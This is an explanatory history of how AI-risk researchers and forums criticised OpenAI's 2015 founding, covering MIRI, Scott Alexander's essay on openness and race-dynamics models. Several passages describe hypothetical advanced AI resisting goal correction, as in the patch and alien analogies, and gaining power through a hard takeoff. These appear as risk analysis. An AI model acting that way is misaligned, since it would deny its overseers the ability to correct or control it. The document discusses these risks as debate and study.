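# AI-Risk Thinkers' Criticism of OpenAI's Founding, 2015 to 2026

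## Before the launch: what AI-risk thinkers feared and what OpenAI promised

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Both believed that advanced AI could endanger humanity, and they presented the laboratory as a way to make the technology turn out well. Some of the sharpest objections came from people who agreed with them about the danger. These researchers, writers, funders and organisations, known here as the AI-risk community, treat advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction or permanent loss of control, and they have argued about OpenAI ever since. The oldest part of the argument concerns the founding, meaning the decision to create the laboratory and the plan its founders announced.

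### What the community feared

In 2015 the community's main text was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. It goes well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do.

Bostrom's readers worried first about the control problem, or how to design an AI that does what its designers intend. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander gave the example of Google Maps, which still occasionally sends a driver towards the edge of a cliff despite years of work by Google's engineers. Google patches the program when this happens, but an AI more capable than its makers might not accept a patch, because changing its goals would interfere with the goals it already has. This could happen without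 any malice if the designers asked for something slightly different from what they wanted.

How bad that is depends partly on how fast AI improves. In a slow takeoff, AI takes years to go from modest to superhuman ability, and people get many chances to notice a fault and correct it. In a hard takeoff, they have little time to react. Alexander imagines a toy system that is about as clever as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. Engineers can only test the system they have at the time, and its good behaviour in January is weak evidence of how it will behave in February.

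Competition can also push developers to skimp on safety so as not to fall behind, a pressure known as race dynamics. Suppose two laboratories both know how to build a superintelligence, and one plans three years of testing while the other plans to switch it on next week. The second will get there first, however conscientious the first is. A developer that expects this has a reason to cut its own testing short. Alexander offered a race of this kind on Slate Star Codex as the more "Bostromian" way to picture AI progress.

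All of these arguments relied on analogies and thought experiments. No AI in 2015 was close to capable enough for these fears to come true, so people who had read the same book could reasonably disagree about how fast a takeoff would be or how hard AI would be to control. Much of the later dispute stems from those disagreements.

### A small field and a hopeful conference

The community was tiny. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, worked on the mathematics of the control problem. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Cambridge had a similar institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The physicist Max Tegmark and several colleagues started the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Much of the conversation took place on LessWrong, a web forum Yudkowsky had set up. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015),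 its executive director, Nate Soares, recalled that in mid-2014 fewer than five people in the world worked full-time on aligning AI with human intentions. A year later, MIRI's research team had three people.

Money came from a handful of people, including Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Peter Thiel, the investor and PayPal co-founder. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists 2015 as apparently the last year of Thiel's giving. Larger philanthropies were only starting to look at the subject. The charity evaluator GiveWell had been examining it, but its staff paused the inquiry when they heard about an upcoming conference and went to that instead, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*.

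The Future of Life Institute held a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, on the organising committee. Bostrom and Musk spoke in a Sunday session on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction, with Yudkowsky on the panel. Ilya Sutskever, who would become OpenAI's research director eleven months later, appears in the group photograph. The organisers admitted no press and forbade anyone to repeat what others had said without their permission.

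Participants left the conference elated. In the institute's year-end review, *2015*, Ariel Conn (2015) put attendance at about 80. She wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about AI safety beforehand, but that by the end essentially everyone there had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Musk then gave $10 million for such research. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute awarded 37 of them about $7 million, from Musk's gift and from the funder Open Philanthropy. MIRI got $300,000. Bostrom got $1.5 million for a new centre on AI strategy, though the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) gives the sum as £1 million, shared with Cambridge. Soares had expected to have to defend the idea that superintelligence was risky. Instead he found a quick consensus and "a shared desire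 to work together", and he guessed that people would one day call the conference the birthplace of the alignment field.

Conn worked for the organisers and Soares ran one of the grantees, so their accounts call for some caution. The letter, the money and the 37 teams are fairly well established, but the desire to work together is harder to confirm. The participants signed a call for research, which is compatible with any number of rival laboratories and any policy on publishing, and the programme had no session devoted to either matter. No document from the meeting committed the leading developers to cooperate.

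It also means that the two sides of the coming quarrel already had ties. In July Bostrom and MIRI won grants from the programme Musk had funded. In December Musk was co-chair of a laboratory for capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful.

### DeepMind, Google and the fear of one owner

The leading AI laboratory in 2015 was DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in 2010 out of the same worries about AI. Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby told Yascha Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on safety. In 2012, Hassabis prompted Elon Musk to add AI to his list of things that might end civilisation. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson (2023) writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* that Musk fell silent for almost a minute, then invested $5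 million in DeepMind, mainly to monitor it.

At the end of 2013 Musk heard that Google meant to buy DeepMind. He and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the sale, and Musk told Hassabis over Skype that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, should not control the future of AI. Google announced the purchase in January 2014. The price was more than $600 million, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*.

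Musk objected to Page on both personal and philosophical grounds. According to Isaacson, the two argued at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Page saw nothing wrong with machines surpassing humanity, which he considered the next stage of evolution. He accused Musk of favouring his own species, and Musk agreed that he did. New York Times reporting in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) dates the party to 2015. If that is right, the argument came after the sale of DeepMind and cannot have prompted Musk's attempt to block it, though Isaacson describes earlier late-night conversations on the same subject.

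Hassabis had also wanted a safeguard. He asked Google for an independent board with the final say over how DeepMind's AI was released, and the board met once, in 2015, at SpaceX. In Isaacson's account, Musk decided that the exercise was worthless. Mallaby told Mounk that the meeting failed because Musk, who chaired it, had set up a competitor. The accounts probably differ because Isaacson relies on Musk and Mallaby on Hassabis. They also disagree about whether Musk planned a rival before or after the meeting, but they agree that the board never met again. By Mallaby's account, DeepMind then spent three years negotiating for some other form of outside oversight and failed to get it. Musk's doubt that a public company would let outsiders govern its most valuable technology looks sound in retrospect, whatever part he played in the failure.

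Musk also held dinners on how to counter Google, and in May 2015 he urged President Obama to regulate AI. He concluded afterwards that Obama understood but would not act. In an email to Musk that same month, Altman suggested that if someone was going to build AI anyway, it would be better if someone other than Google did it (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Musk was still describing OpenAI as a "counterweight to Google" in a 2023 tweet that Fortune (2023) reprinted.

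Fears about who would control AGI were of two kinds. One was that the wrong person would control it, such as Google's Larry Page, who seemed not to mind much if machines replaced us. The other was that any single owner would be dangerous, however decent. Altman leaned towards the second. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported that he was still warning about control in too few hands in August 2026, when he ran one of the few companies that might hold it. Musk's view is less clear. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, raises the possibility that his worry was specific to Google, since he later folded his own AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate. The distinction matters because the first fear calls for a rival laboratory with better people in charge, while the second calls for spreading the technology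 around.

Hassabis had instead hoped to gather the best AI developers into one team that could take its time, an idea the same post likens to a Manhattan Project. For people who shared that hope, Mallaby writes, OpenAI's founding was "the Fall", and Hassabis felt that Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had attended DeepMind's safety meeting and used what they heard to double-cross him.

### The announcement of 11 December 2015

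Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Sutskever set out the plan in *Introducing OpenAI* (2015). The laboratory would be a nonprofit that aimed to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a return. They thought human-level AI was hard to predict. When it came within reach, they wanted there to be a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

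The donors were Altman, Brockman, Musk, Hoffman, Thiel, Y Combinator's Jessica Livingston, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. Together they had "committed $1 billion", and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Retellings sometimes put the total above $1 billion, but the post does not. Musk had pressed for the $1 billion figure in a private email, also in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, so that the group would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook.

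OpenAI was enthusiastic about publishing but made only a loose commitment to it. It said it would "strongly encourage" its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. In most of the dispute, "openness" means this free release of research, code or models. The founders also believed that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and spread as broadly and evenly as possible.

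OpenAI's founders may have promised to distribute AI only as broadly as was safe. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted the press release on the Future of Life Institute's site the day it came out, and in that copy the founders want AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". OpenAI's page in 2026 has only "as possible", which removes the condition from the promise. Alexander also left out "safely" when he quoted the line six days after the launch, so the shorter wording may be nearly as old as the longer one.

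Apart from "safely", no form of the word "safe" occurs in the text. The text does say that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", which could include the control problem, but it describes no programme of work on that problem. Nor does it mention any check on what the laboratory would release, although three weeks earlier Altman had proposed to Musk, in an email that OpenAI later published, that the board would have to approve the release of anything that might compromise humanity's safety.

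### "Many AIs": the Levy interview

The founders explained their reasoning more fully to the journalist Steven Levy, in an interview for the online magazine Backchannel that Slate Star Codex quotes at length. Musk described a choice between many AIs and a small number of AIs, and said, "We think probably many is good." Altman went further than the announcement had. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said it would be open source and usable by everyone, not just Google, and that anything the group developed would be available to all. People who adapted the work would not have to share their changes. This was in tension with the aim of countering Google, since Google could take whatever OpenAI published and keep the improvements to itself.

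Levy asked whether OpenAI would empower Dr. Evil if he used its technology. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman said that most humans are good and together contain the few who aren't, and that a world of many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He saw the danger in a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else, because nothing could push back if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Isaacson's account suggests that the founders had already reached this view in private. He reports that Musk and Altman compared a few corporate systems with many independent ones over dinner and decided that competing systems would act as checks and balances on one another.

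The argument is respectable and resembles the case for dividing power in a constitution. But it depends on assumptions that readers of *Superintelligence* had learned to doubt. The AIs must be roughly equal in strength, which is plausible in a slow takeoff but much less so in a hard one, where the first system to improve quickly far surpasses the rest. They must also do what their owners want, because otherwise having mostly good owners is no protection. Altman did allow for an AI going wrong, and other AIs might restrain a single faulty one, but that helps less if they all derive from the same published code and share the fault. And defence must not be much harder than attack, because otherwise the occasional bad actor needs to succeed only once. Alexander replied within the week that if anybody at all had usable control over the first superintelligence, that would already be better than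 we had any right to expect.

### Two questions

Critics would raise two objections, often together. The first was about whether anyone should freely publish AI science and code if the result might be a superintelligence that nobody could control. The AI-risk community never agreed on this. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, noted the disagreement in *Clopen AI* (2016) and pointed out that many people had good reason to fear concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands.

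The second question is whether another leading laboratory should exist at all. The LessWrong post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that however dangerous DeepMind was on its own, a credible close competitor made it more dangerous. This question is separate from openness, since OpenAI would still have added a competitor if it had kept every result secret, and DeepMind could have created all the risks of openness by putting its code on the internet even if nobody had founded OpenAI.

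## December 2015 to 2016: how AI-risk organisations and forums received the launch

AI-risk organisations mostly congratulated OpenAI on its launch or said nothing. That December, objections to openness and to the existence of another leading laboratory appeared mainly on blogs and in forum comments.

### MIRI's launch-day post

Nate Soares responded for MIRI on the day of the announcement. In *OpenAI and other news* (2015), he called the launch the biggest news of a month that had already brought a $15 million grant for a new AI research centre at Cambridge. He had been talking to Altman and Brockman while they put their team together, and he wrote that they were keenly interested in making sure AI had a positive impact. He was "excited to see OpenAI joining the space" and looked forward to the two groups collaborating. He was also optimistic that OpenAI would produce promising research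 on the control problem as well as on capabilities.

The post contains no criticism. Soares quoted the founders' promise to distribute AI broadly without commenting on it. He didn't discuss whether OpenAI should publish its work or whether a second leading laboratory would put pressure on DeepMind, and he gave no details of the collaboration he expected. He could have raised any doubts privately in his earlier conversations with the founders, but he didn't mention whether he did.

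His quotation includes the word "safely", as does the copy that Conn posted. Both date from launch day, so OpenAI's original text likely contained the word.

MIRI also had practical reasons to be friendly. It was a small group in the middle of its winter fundraiser, while OpenAI had pledges of $1 billion and a team of well-known machine-learning researchers. If OpenAI was going to exist regardless, MIRI could probably influence it more as a collaborator than as an opponent, though Soares didn't give this as his reason.

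### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute took no position of its own. Conn reposted the press release without comment. The institute also reposted an interview with Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, under the title *Inside OpenAI*, and on 17 December it ran Alexander's critical essay from Slate Star Codex as a guest post.

Ten days later, Krakovna (2015) wrote in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* that open-sourcing the research seemed clearly good in the short and medium term, but raised "some concerns in the long run" as researchers got closer to general AI. She added that OpenAI would decide case by case what to release. One of its researchers had told an interviewer that the laboratory had no obligation to share everything, and that its name was a misnomer in that sense. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's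 promise to Levy to make everything available.

Krakovna's reservation was mild and only about openness. She didn't seem to mind that there was another laboratory. She wrote about OpenAI alongside Geometric Intelligence, a startup announced at the same conference, and looked forward to seeing what the variety of approaches would produce.

In the institute's review of the year, published on 31 December, Conn described Musk's $10 million gift and a media dinner in June where Sutskever spoke, but did not mention OpenAI's launch. The omission is probably because the review was mostly about the institute's own activities. Tact towards Musk as a donor is a less likely reason, since the institute had reprinted Alexander's essay two weeks earlier.

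### The argument on LessWrong

LessWrong users were much less restrained. One had been sure that Altman, who had spent months talking about AI risk, was arranging to fund MIRI, and wondered why he had started his own nonprofit instead. The same user then suggested it was because MIRI worked on keeping strong AI safe once it existed, while OpenAI was trying to speed up its arrival.

Another user thought a nonprofit doing practical AI research, as OpenAI planned to, would be new, since there were already several AI-safety think tanks and MIRI's work was abstract and hard to measure. The user added that starting a new organisation let the founders keep control and hire researchers they believed in. Someone else argued that a donor can fund misguided safety research for years without finding out, whereas a laboratory that builds AI gets results anyone can measure, which sustain it and attract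 good researchers.

This explains fairly well why Altman and Musk might have preferred a new laboratory to a donation to MIRI. It doesn't answer the worry about speed, since there may have been a good reason why no such laboratory existed.

The worry about speed was that capabilities research would outpace safety research, which then wouldn't be ready in time. One user doubted that publishing deep-learning results would help safety research gain any ground. The best reply was that the field was probably short of talent rather than money, so $1 billion would mostly move researchers between employers, and OpenAI could speed up the field only by making it more open and better connected. Safety research might even gain if some of those connections were with MIRI. But OpenAI was promising the kind of openness that would speed up the field, and a collaboration with MIRI didn't yet exist. The user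 who made the argument concluded that it was too early to tell.

The founders' case for many AIs also got a mixed reception. One user pointed out that people who did not expect a hard takeoff had good reason to prefer many slightly superhuman AIs to a single one. Someone replied that whoever owned the most processors could still run the most AIs, so giving everyone the same code would not give everyone the same power. Another objection was that if making an AI safe is much harder than making it intelligent, many AIs created at about the same time will probably all be unsafe, and having more of them won't help. Others compared the plan to handing out bioweapons or nuclear reactors, and one noted that an attacker can choose the building with the weakest defences.

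Some users thought OpenAI had more room for caution than its critics believed. Altman's remarks to Levy had suggested a permissive software licence, which would not force OpenAI to keep publishing if it later decided that publishing was unwise. Another user guessed, without offering evidence, that the talk of openness was partly diplomatic, because a $1 billion AI project with such prominent backers would otherwise look like a grab for power, and because a mission more focused on safety would have driven away allies.

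Participants also discussed what donors should do. A gift to MIRI was now less valuable if OpenAI was going to do the same work, but MIRI needed money more urgently if OpenAI was going to hasten AI without much thought for safety. One person reported raising a quarterly donation to MIRI by 5% of income after hearing the news.

These few dozen comments came mostly from people with no inside knowledge, so they are poor evidence of what the community as a whole believed. They do show that the objection to speeding up AI dates from OpenAI's launch and didn't depend on anything the laboratory did later.

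### MIRI's answer in October 2016

Some modest collaboration followed over the next year. In June 2016 researchers from OpenAI, Google and Stanford released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of practical research problems. In a strategy update that August, MIRI (2016) cited the paper as one sign that work on the control problem was going "(relatively) mainstream". MIRI did not criticise OpenAI in the update, but argued that its own work was still needed. It said it focused on the long-term, high-stakes parts of the problem that least suited the incentives of universities and companies, and that hardly anyone else would take on.

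Soares and Krakovna also helped run a discussion of AI safety at a conference that OpenAI hosted in its new office that autumn. Krakovna (2016) reports in *OpenAI Unconference on Machine Learning* that someone asked how an AI's goals could represent the values of all humanity. The moderators divided the question in two. Designers would have to get the AI's values into the small range that is compatible with human life at all, and then find a fair average within that range. The moderators said that people tend to notice how much human values differ, so they overestimate the difficulty of the averaging and underestimate the difficulty of getting into the range. This is quite similar to Alexander's reply to the founders about Dr. Evil, but Soares and Krakovna did not present it as a criticism of OpenAI.

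MIRI gave its fullest public assessment of OpenAI on 12 October 2016, in an "Ask MIRI Anything" session on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to use their money and careers to do as much good as possible (MIRI, 2016). A reader asked what MIRI thought of OpenAI, whether the two were competing for talent and for control of the public story about AI safety, and what would persuade them to merge.

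Rob Bensinger, who ran MIRI's research communications, put OpenAI in the same category as DeepMind. He saw it as mainly a capabilities organisation, though one with an unusual interest in long-term safety. It was too young to say much about, but MIRI regarded its staff as collaborators and was on good terms with many of them. He then went through the ways in which OpenAI's existence had changed MIRI's plans:

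- OpenAI was better placed than MIRI to persuade people that long-run AI risk was serious, especially sceptics, so MIRI could do less of that work.
- More leading laboratories meant more opportunities for conflicts and arms races, which Bensinger called a serious risk. MIRI was therefore spending more of its outreach time on encouraging the big developers to cooperate.
- As a nonprofit with a stated interest in collaboration, OpenAI might be a useful mediator between them.
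- Interest in safety among machine-learning researchers at OpenAI and Google made it more worthwhile for MIRI to build ties with that field. This was one reason for its new research programme on machine learning.
- More money for cutting-edge research would bring AGI sooner, so MIRI was giving slightly more attention to work that would be useful if AGI came soon.

Two of these points are objections to the founding. The arms-race point is the objection to having another leading laboratory, and the point about money is the LessWrong worry about speed. Bensinger presented both as facts for MIRI to plan around, blamed no one, and never said whether the harm outweighed the good. He did not mention openness in his answer, but elsewhere in the session MIRI's staff said they would have to be careful with any of their own results that might help someone build a misaligned AI, and referred readers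 to Bostrom's work on openness.

The hope that OpenAI could mediate looks like the weakest part of the answer. Its founders had meant it as a counterweight to Google, so it was a party to the rivalry. Bensinger said only that OpenAI "might be" useful in this way and gave no example of it happening.

### Did the politeness hide alarm?

In November 2021, Soares corrected his launch-day post, striking out the sentence about being excited and optimistic and adding a note that called it potentially misleading. He remembered feeling "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" and writing only from the optimism. He also regretted that the sentence could be read as welcoming OpenAI's capabilities research. He had meant that OpenAI was mainly a capabilities organisation, but that he hoped it would also do a good amount of alignment research.

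So at least one polite statement did leave out serious doubts. But Soares wrote the note from memory almost six years later and marked his recollection as uncertain, and OpenAI's conduct in the meantime may have influenced it. He also didn't say whether he had been pessimistic about openness, racing, the founders' grasp of the control problem, or something else.

Judging by what was written at the time, MIRI spoke freely about the danger of AI but kept quiet about OpenAI. In the October 2016 session, Soares guessed that humanity had "a fairly low probability of success, with wide error bars". In the same session, MIRI's staff called most of the leading AI teams fairly safety-conscious and expected them to adopt any safety tools that clearly worked. They also listed researchers whose work they followed, including Paul Christiano, a long-time MIRI collaborator who was by then at OpenAI. MIRI's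 staff in 2016 may have liked and respected the people at OpenAI even while thinking humanity would probably fail, rather than hiding alarm about the lab.

Some people were more worried in private than the organisations were in public. Alexander wrote in December 2015 that talking to people in the field had given him the impression that competition was heating up. He didn't name them, and they seem to have been worried about the race as a whole rather than OpenAI alone.

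### What Yudkowsky said in public

Yudkowsky became the harshest critic of OpenAI's founding, but searches turn up no public statement from 2015 or 2016 in which he mentions OpenAI by name. He may have written one in a comment or social media post that is now hard to find. MIRI did not list him among the likely participants in its October 2016 session, and it reported in its August update that he was dividing his time between research and writing about alignment theory.

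The nearest thing to a response is Eliezer Yudkowsky's email interview with the science writer John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, which MIRI announced on 2 March 2016 in the blog post *John Horgan interviews Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Asked what he would do as king of the world, Yudkowsky said the obvious thing would be a Manhattan Project on an island. Researchers there would earn as much as they could at top hedge funds, and could work together on AGI without their publications "automatically moving us closer to the end of the world".

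That is a strong statement against openness, less than three months after OpenAI had said it would encourage its researchers to publish. But he was answering a hypothetical question, saw roughly zero hope of such a project ever happening, and did not mention OpenAI there.

He also explained to Horgan why he took a hard takeoff seriously. Suppose an AI's improvement to itself makes it clever enough to find another improvement *k* times as large. If *k* stays below 1, each improvement is smaller than the last and the process fizzles out. If *k* stays above 1 for long enough, the improvements keep growing. With *k* at 1.5, the tenth further improvement would be about 58 times the size of the original one. Yudkowsky argued that computer chess and human evolution were evidence against the idea that progress must slow down near the human level. If he was right, the founders' plan for many AIs to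 keep one another in check would face a serious problem, though he did not apply the argument to OpenAI in those answers.

The only record of his dismay at the launch is from later. In a quotation collected on Quotewise, he looks back on his reaction in 2015 and calls OpenAI "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He may well have thought so at the time, since it fits what he told Horgan about publication, but nothing he is known to have published in 2015 or 2016 confirms it.

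## December 2015: Scott Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?"

Alexander made the fullest early case against openness in "Should AI Be Open?", which the Future of Life Institute reprinted on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch. He thought the founders were guarding against the lesser of two disasters. They wanted to stop one company from owning a powerful AI by giving everyone AI that perhaps nobody could control.

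### A bomb made from car parts

The essay on Slate Star Codex begins with H.G. Wells, who predicted atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free* and expected them to frighten humanity into forming a world government. Alexander imagines a group of rich and educated people in 1920 who share Wells's worries. They fear that the first country with the bomb will rule the world, so they set up their own Manhattan Project. They learn that the bomb needs uranium, which is so scarce that one country could control the whole supply. They then invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can make from parts of a Model T Ford. If the builder makes a mistake, the bomb usually explodes on the workbench and destroys half the planet. The group declares victory over atomic despotism and sends instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

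In the story, a clumsy builder can cause harm without meaning to. Alexander thought the same was true of AI, so he had little patience with Levy's question about Dr. Evil. He thought it mattered who used a superintelligence only if someone was able to use it.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with two characters. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral skips the tests, so he wins any fair race to build AI. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good.

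A team that is far enough ahead can use its lead to test its AI. Suppose Dr. Good is three years ahead and needs two years for her tests. If she keeps her work secret, she can switch on a safe AI with a year to spare. If she publishes as she goes, she has no lead, and Dr. Amoral can run her design two years before she finishes testing it.

The danger grows with the number of readers of the design, since only one of them has to be reckless. If 500 groups could run it, and each independently had a 1% chance of doing so without testing it, the chance that at least one would is about 99%. Alexander wrote that openness risks letting "the most careless person in the world" set the speed of AI research.

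Two years earlier, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had modeled a similar race mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", *e*, which runs from 0, if a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

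In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), as long as that is below 1. With two teams, and with µ and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%.

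If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, and the risk in the two-team example rises to 67%. In this model, a leader that published everything would presumably lose its safety along with its lead. This is an inference, since the model covers knowledge of rivals' strength, not shared code. Armstrong and colleagues also suggested that sharing discoveries could make the race safer by building trust between teams and reducing enmity, so openness could either raise or lower the risk.

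All the teams in the model want to avoid a disaster, but they cut corners anyway. Alexander's argument may therefore not require anyone as careless as his fictional Dr. Amoral.

### Why he expected AI to be fast and hard to control

Alexander agreed that the founders' plan made the most sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. His case against it depended on a hard takeoff and a difficult control problem, and he gave reasons to expect both.

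His first reason to expect a hard takeoff was that evolution had already produced something like one. It took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He rated brains by how much evolutionary work they took, putting cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. Almost all the practical differences in intelligence fall in a tiny part of that scale, which an AI might cross very quickly.

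His second reason was that human intelligence seems to have mundane limits that computers don't, such as the size of head that fits through a birth canal. Once researchers had found the basic principles, perhaps when their AI was about as intelligent as a cow, they might reach human intelligence by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by multiplying that number by ten.

This is the more doubtful of the two. A commenter called Gbdub pointed out that blue whales have enormous brains but no space programme, and that a cow with more neurons might just be a clever cow. Another, Ruben, cited research suggesting that energy use limits brain size more than the birth canal does. If so, computers face an equivalent limit, since they also need power.

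To explain the control problem, Alexander compared an AI that refuses a patch to humans visited by aliens who say that they created us, that they meant us to eat our children, and that we should line up for the corrected gene. He wrote that we would understand the mistake and still fight them.

A commenter called Daniel replied that people could test whether faults get worse as programs get cleverer. If a program as clever as a rat had much worse bugs than one as clever as a flatworm, a laboratory could alert everyone by publishing its results, and governments could regulate the field. Alexander answered that some faults appear only at human level. Evolution gave animals a sex drive so that they would reproduce, and this worked for flatworms, rats and monkeys. Then humans invented contraceptives, which exposed a flaw that nobody could have found by studying rats. The example shows that tests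 on weak systems can miss a fault, but they might still catch many others.

Alexander was originally more certain about how AI would develop than the essay now suggests. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Slate Star Codex essay, he wrote, "I think we live in a different world", meaning one where AI becomes superhuman quickly (a "hard takeoff") and is very difficult to control without preparation. In the current text, he only considers what would happen in such a world. The early version also appealed to what most people thinking about AI risk believed. A commenter compared this to citing Bible scholars on the divinity of Christ, and the phrase no longer appears, possibly for that reason. The revised argument is easier to defend because a hard takeoff doesn't have to be likely, only likely enough that nobody should bet humanity's survival against it.

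### Four cases

Takeoff could be slow or hard, and control could be easy or difficult, which makes four cases. Alexander discussed three of them, one only in passing.

| | Control is easy | Control is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Openness helps, because no sole owner can gather too much power (Alexander) | Unclear: more people can find faults, and more people can run faulty systems (inferred) |
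| **Hard takeoff** | Openness hurts, because it arms Dr. Evil before governments can react (Alexander) | Openness hurts most, because Dr. Amoral switches the AI on before Dr. Good has finished testing (Alexander) |

Alexander doubted that spreading the technology would protect people in a hard takeoff with easy control, though the founders might have argued that it was the only protection there because a single owner would be at its most powerful. In a hard takeoff, little time would pass between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody really "has" the AIs at all, so giving everyone a copy would achieve little.

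The inferred case is the hardest to judge, and Daniel's suggestion is most persuasive there. If AI improved over many years, outsiders could study published systems and warn people about their faults while they were still too weak to do much damage. But a race could still tempt developers to ignore the warnings.

### The harms that openness would prevent

Alexander then asked why the future the founders feared would be so bad. He considered several versions of it on Slate Star Codex and found none bad enough to justify the risk.

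Alexander considered the worries that one company might dominate software everyone needs and that AI might make the rich richer. Microsoft had dominated with Windows, which frightened people for a while, but Apple and Google then overtook it. Alexander found the worry about inequality odd because software costs almost nothing to copy, and he pointed out that Google gives its search engine away. Rich people might get better versions, but he didn't think that was comparable to the likely destruction of the human race.

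Alexander also considered that a company might use AI to become extremely powerful. He expected the government to break it up or regulate it. To overpower the United States, a company would have to go from fairly weak to stronger than the army before anyone noticed. That would be a hard takeoff, in which the founders' plan would no longer work. The last possibility was that a company would do all this in secret. Alexander preferred constitutional government to rule by Google, but he asked whether Larry Page would be worse than some existing rulers, especially with a superintelligent adviser and no more scarcity.

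Page was an unfortunate example for Alexander to choose. If Isaacson's account is right, Musk feared Page because Page didn't mind machines replacing humanity. Alexander probably didn't know this, but it makes rule by Page look much closer to the outcome Alexander feared most.

He also said much more about how bad each outcome would be than about how likely it was. Even a small added risk of extinction may be too much to accept in order to prevent another Microsoft. That is less obvious when the alternative is a dictatorship that a superintelligence could keep in power forever, and Microsoft's decline is no evidence that such a regime would fall.

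### An act of desperation?

Alexander found it hard to believe that the founders had missed all this. Musk, Altman and Thiel were worried about AI, and he thought they were well informed. His biggest hope was that they knew something he didn't. Failing that, he hoped they had made a simple mistake, since they corrected their mistakes quickly.

Alexander feared that OpenAI's founders understood the danger and felt they had no better option. If the race to build AI was as heated as his conversations with people in the field suggested, a careful team might be unable to keep up. OpenAI might then be such a team's desperate attempt to get ahead, with help from universities and open-source programmers, so that at least some safety research got done. Alexander said he wouldn't question that decision if better-informed people had made it. He hoped they would take safety research seriously and have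 some way of deciding which results not to share too quickly.

Alexander's criticism was gentler than much of what critics said later. He objected to openness but treated the new laboratory as a symptom of the AI race. He did not accuse OpenAI of causing a race or say that it should not exist.

### Bombs, plans and supercomputers

The bomb story assumes that the device is cheap and that a single mistake is fatal, which is most of what Alexander had to prove. One commenter, Salem, rejected the comparison because intelligence is not the same as power. Salem thought that an AI could do only what its connections to the world allowed, so distributing it widely was an excellent way to reduce the risk. Another commenter, Nathan, drew the opposite conclusion, that keeping AI in few hands would make it less likely that someone would connect it to something dangerous. Others thought that a clever enough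 AI could get money and pay people to act for it, so its initial connections would matter less.

Alexander also drew on real nuclear history, writing that the United States had the bomb to itself for a few years and mostly didn't exploit the advantage, and that several countries have it now and "things are pretty okay". This is some evidence that the world can survive a monopoly on a dangerous technology, though it is only one case. Another commenter recalled the Cuban missile crisis and other occasions when luck prevented a nuclear war. These near misses make "pretty okay" sound complacent, but they give little reason to let more people have the bomb.

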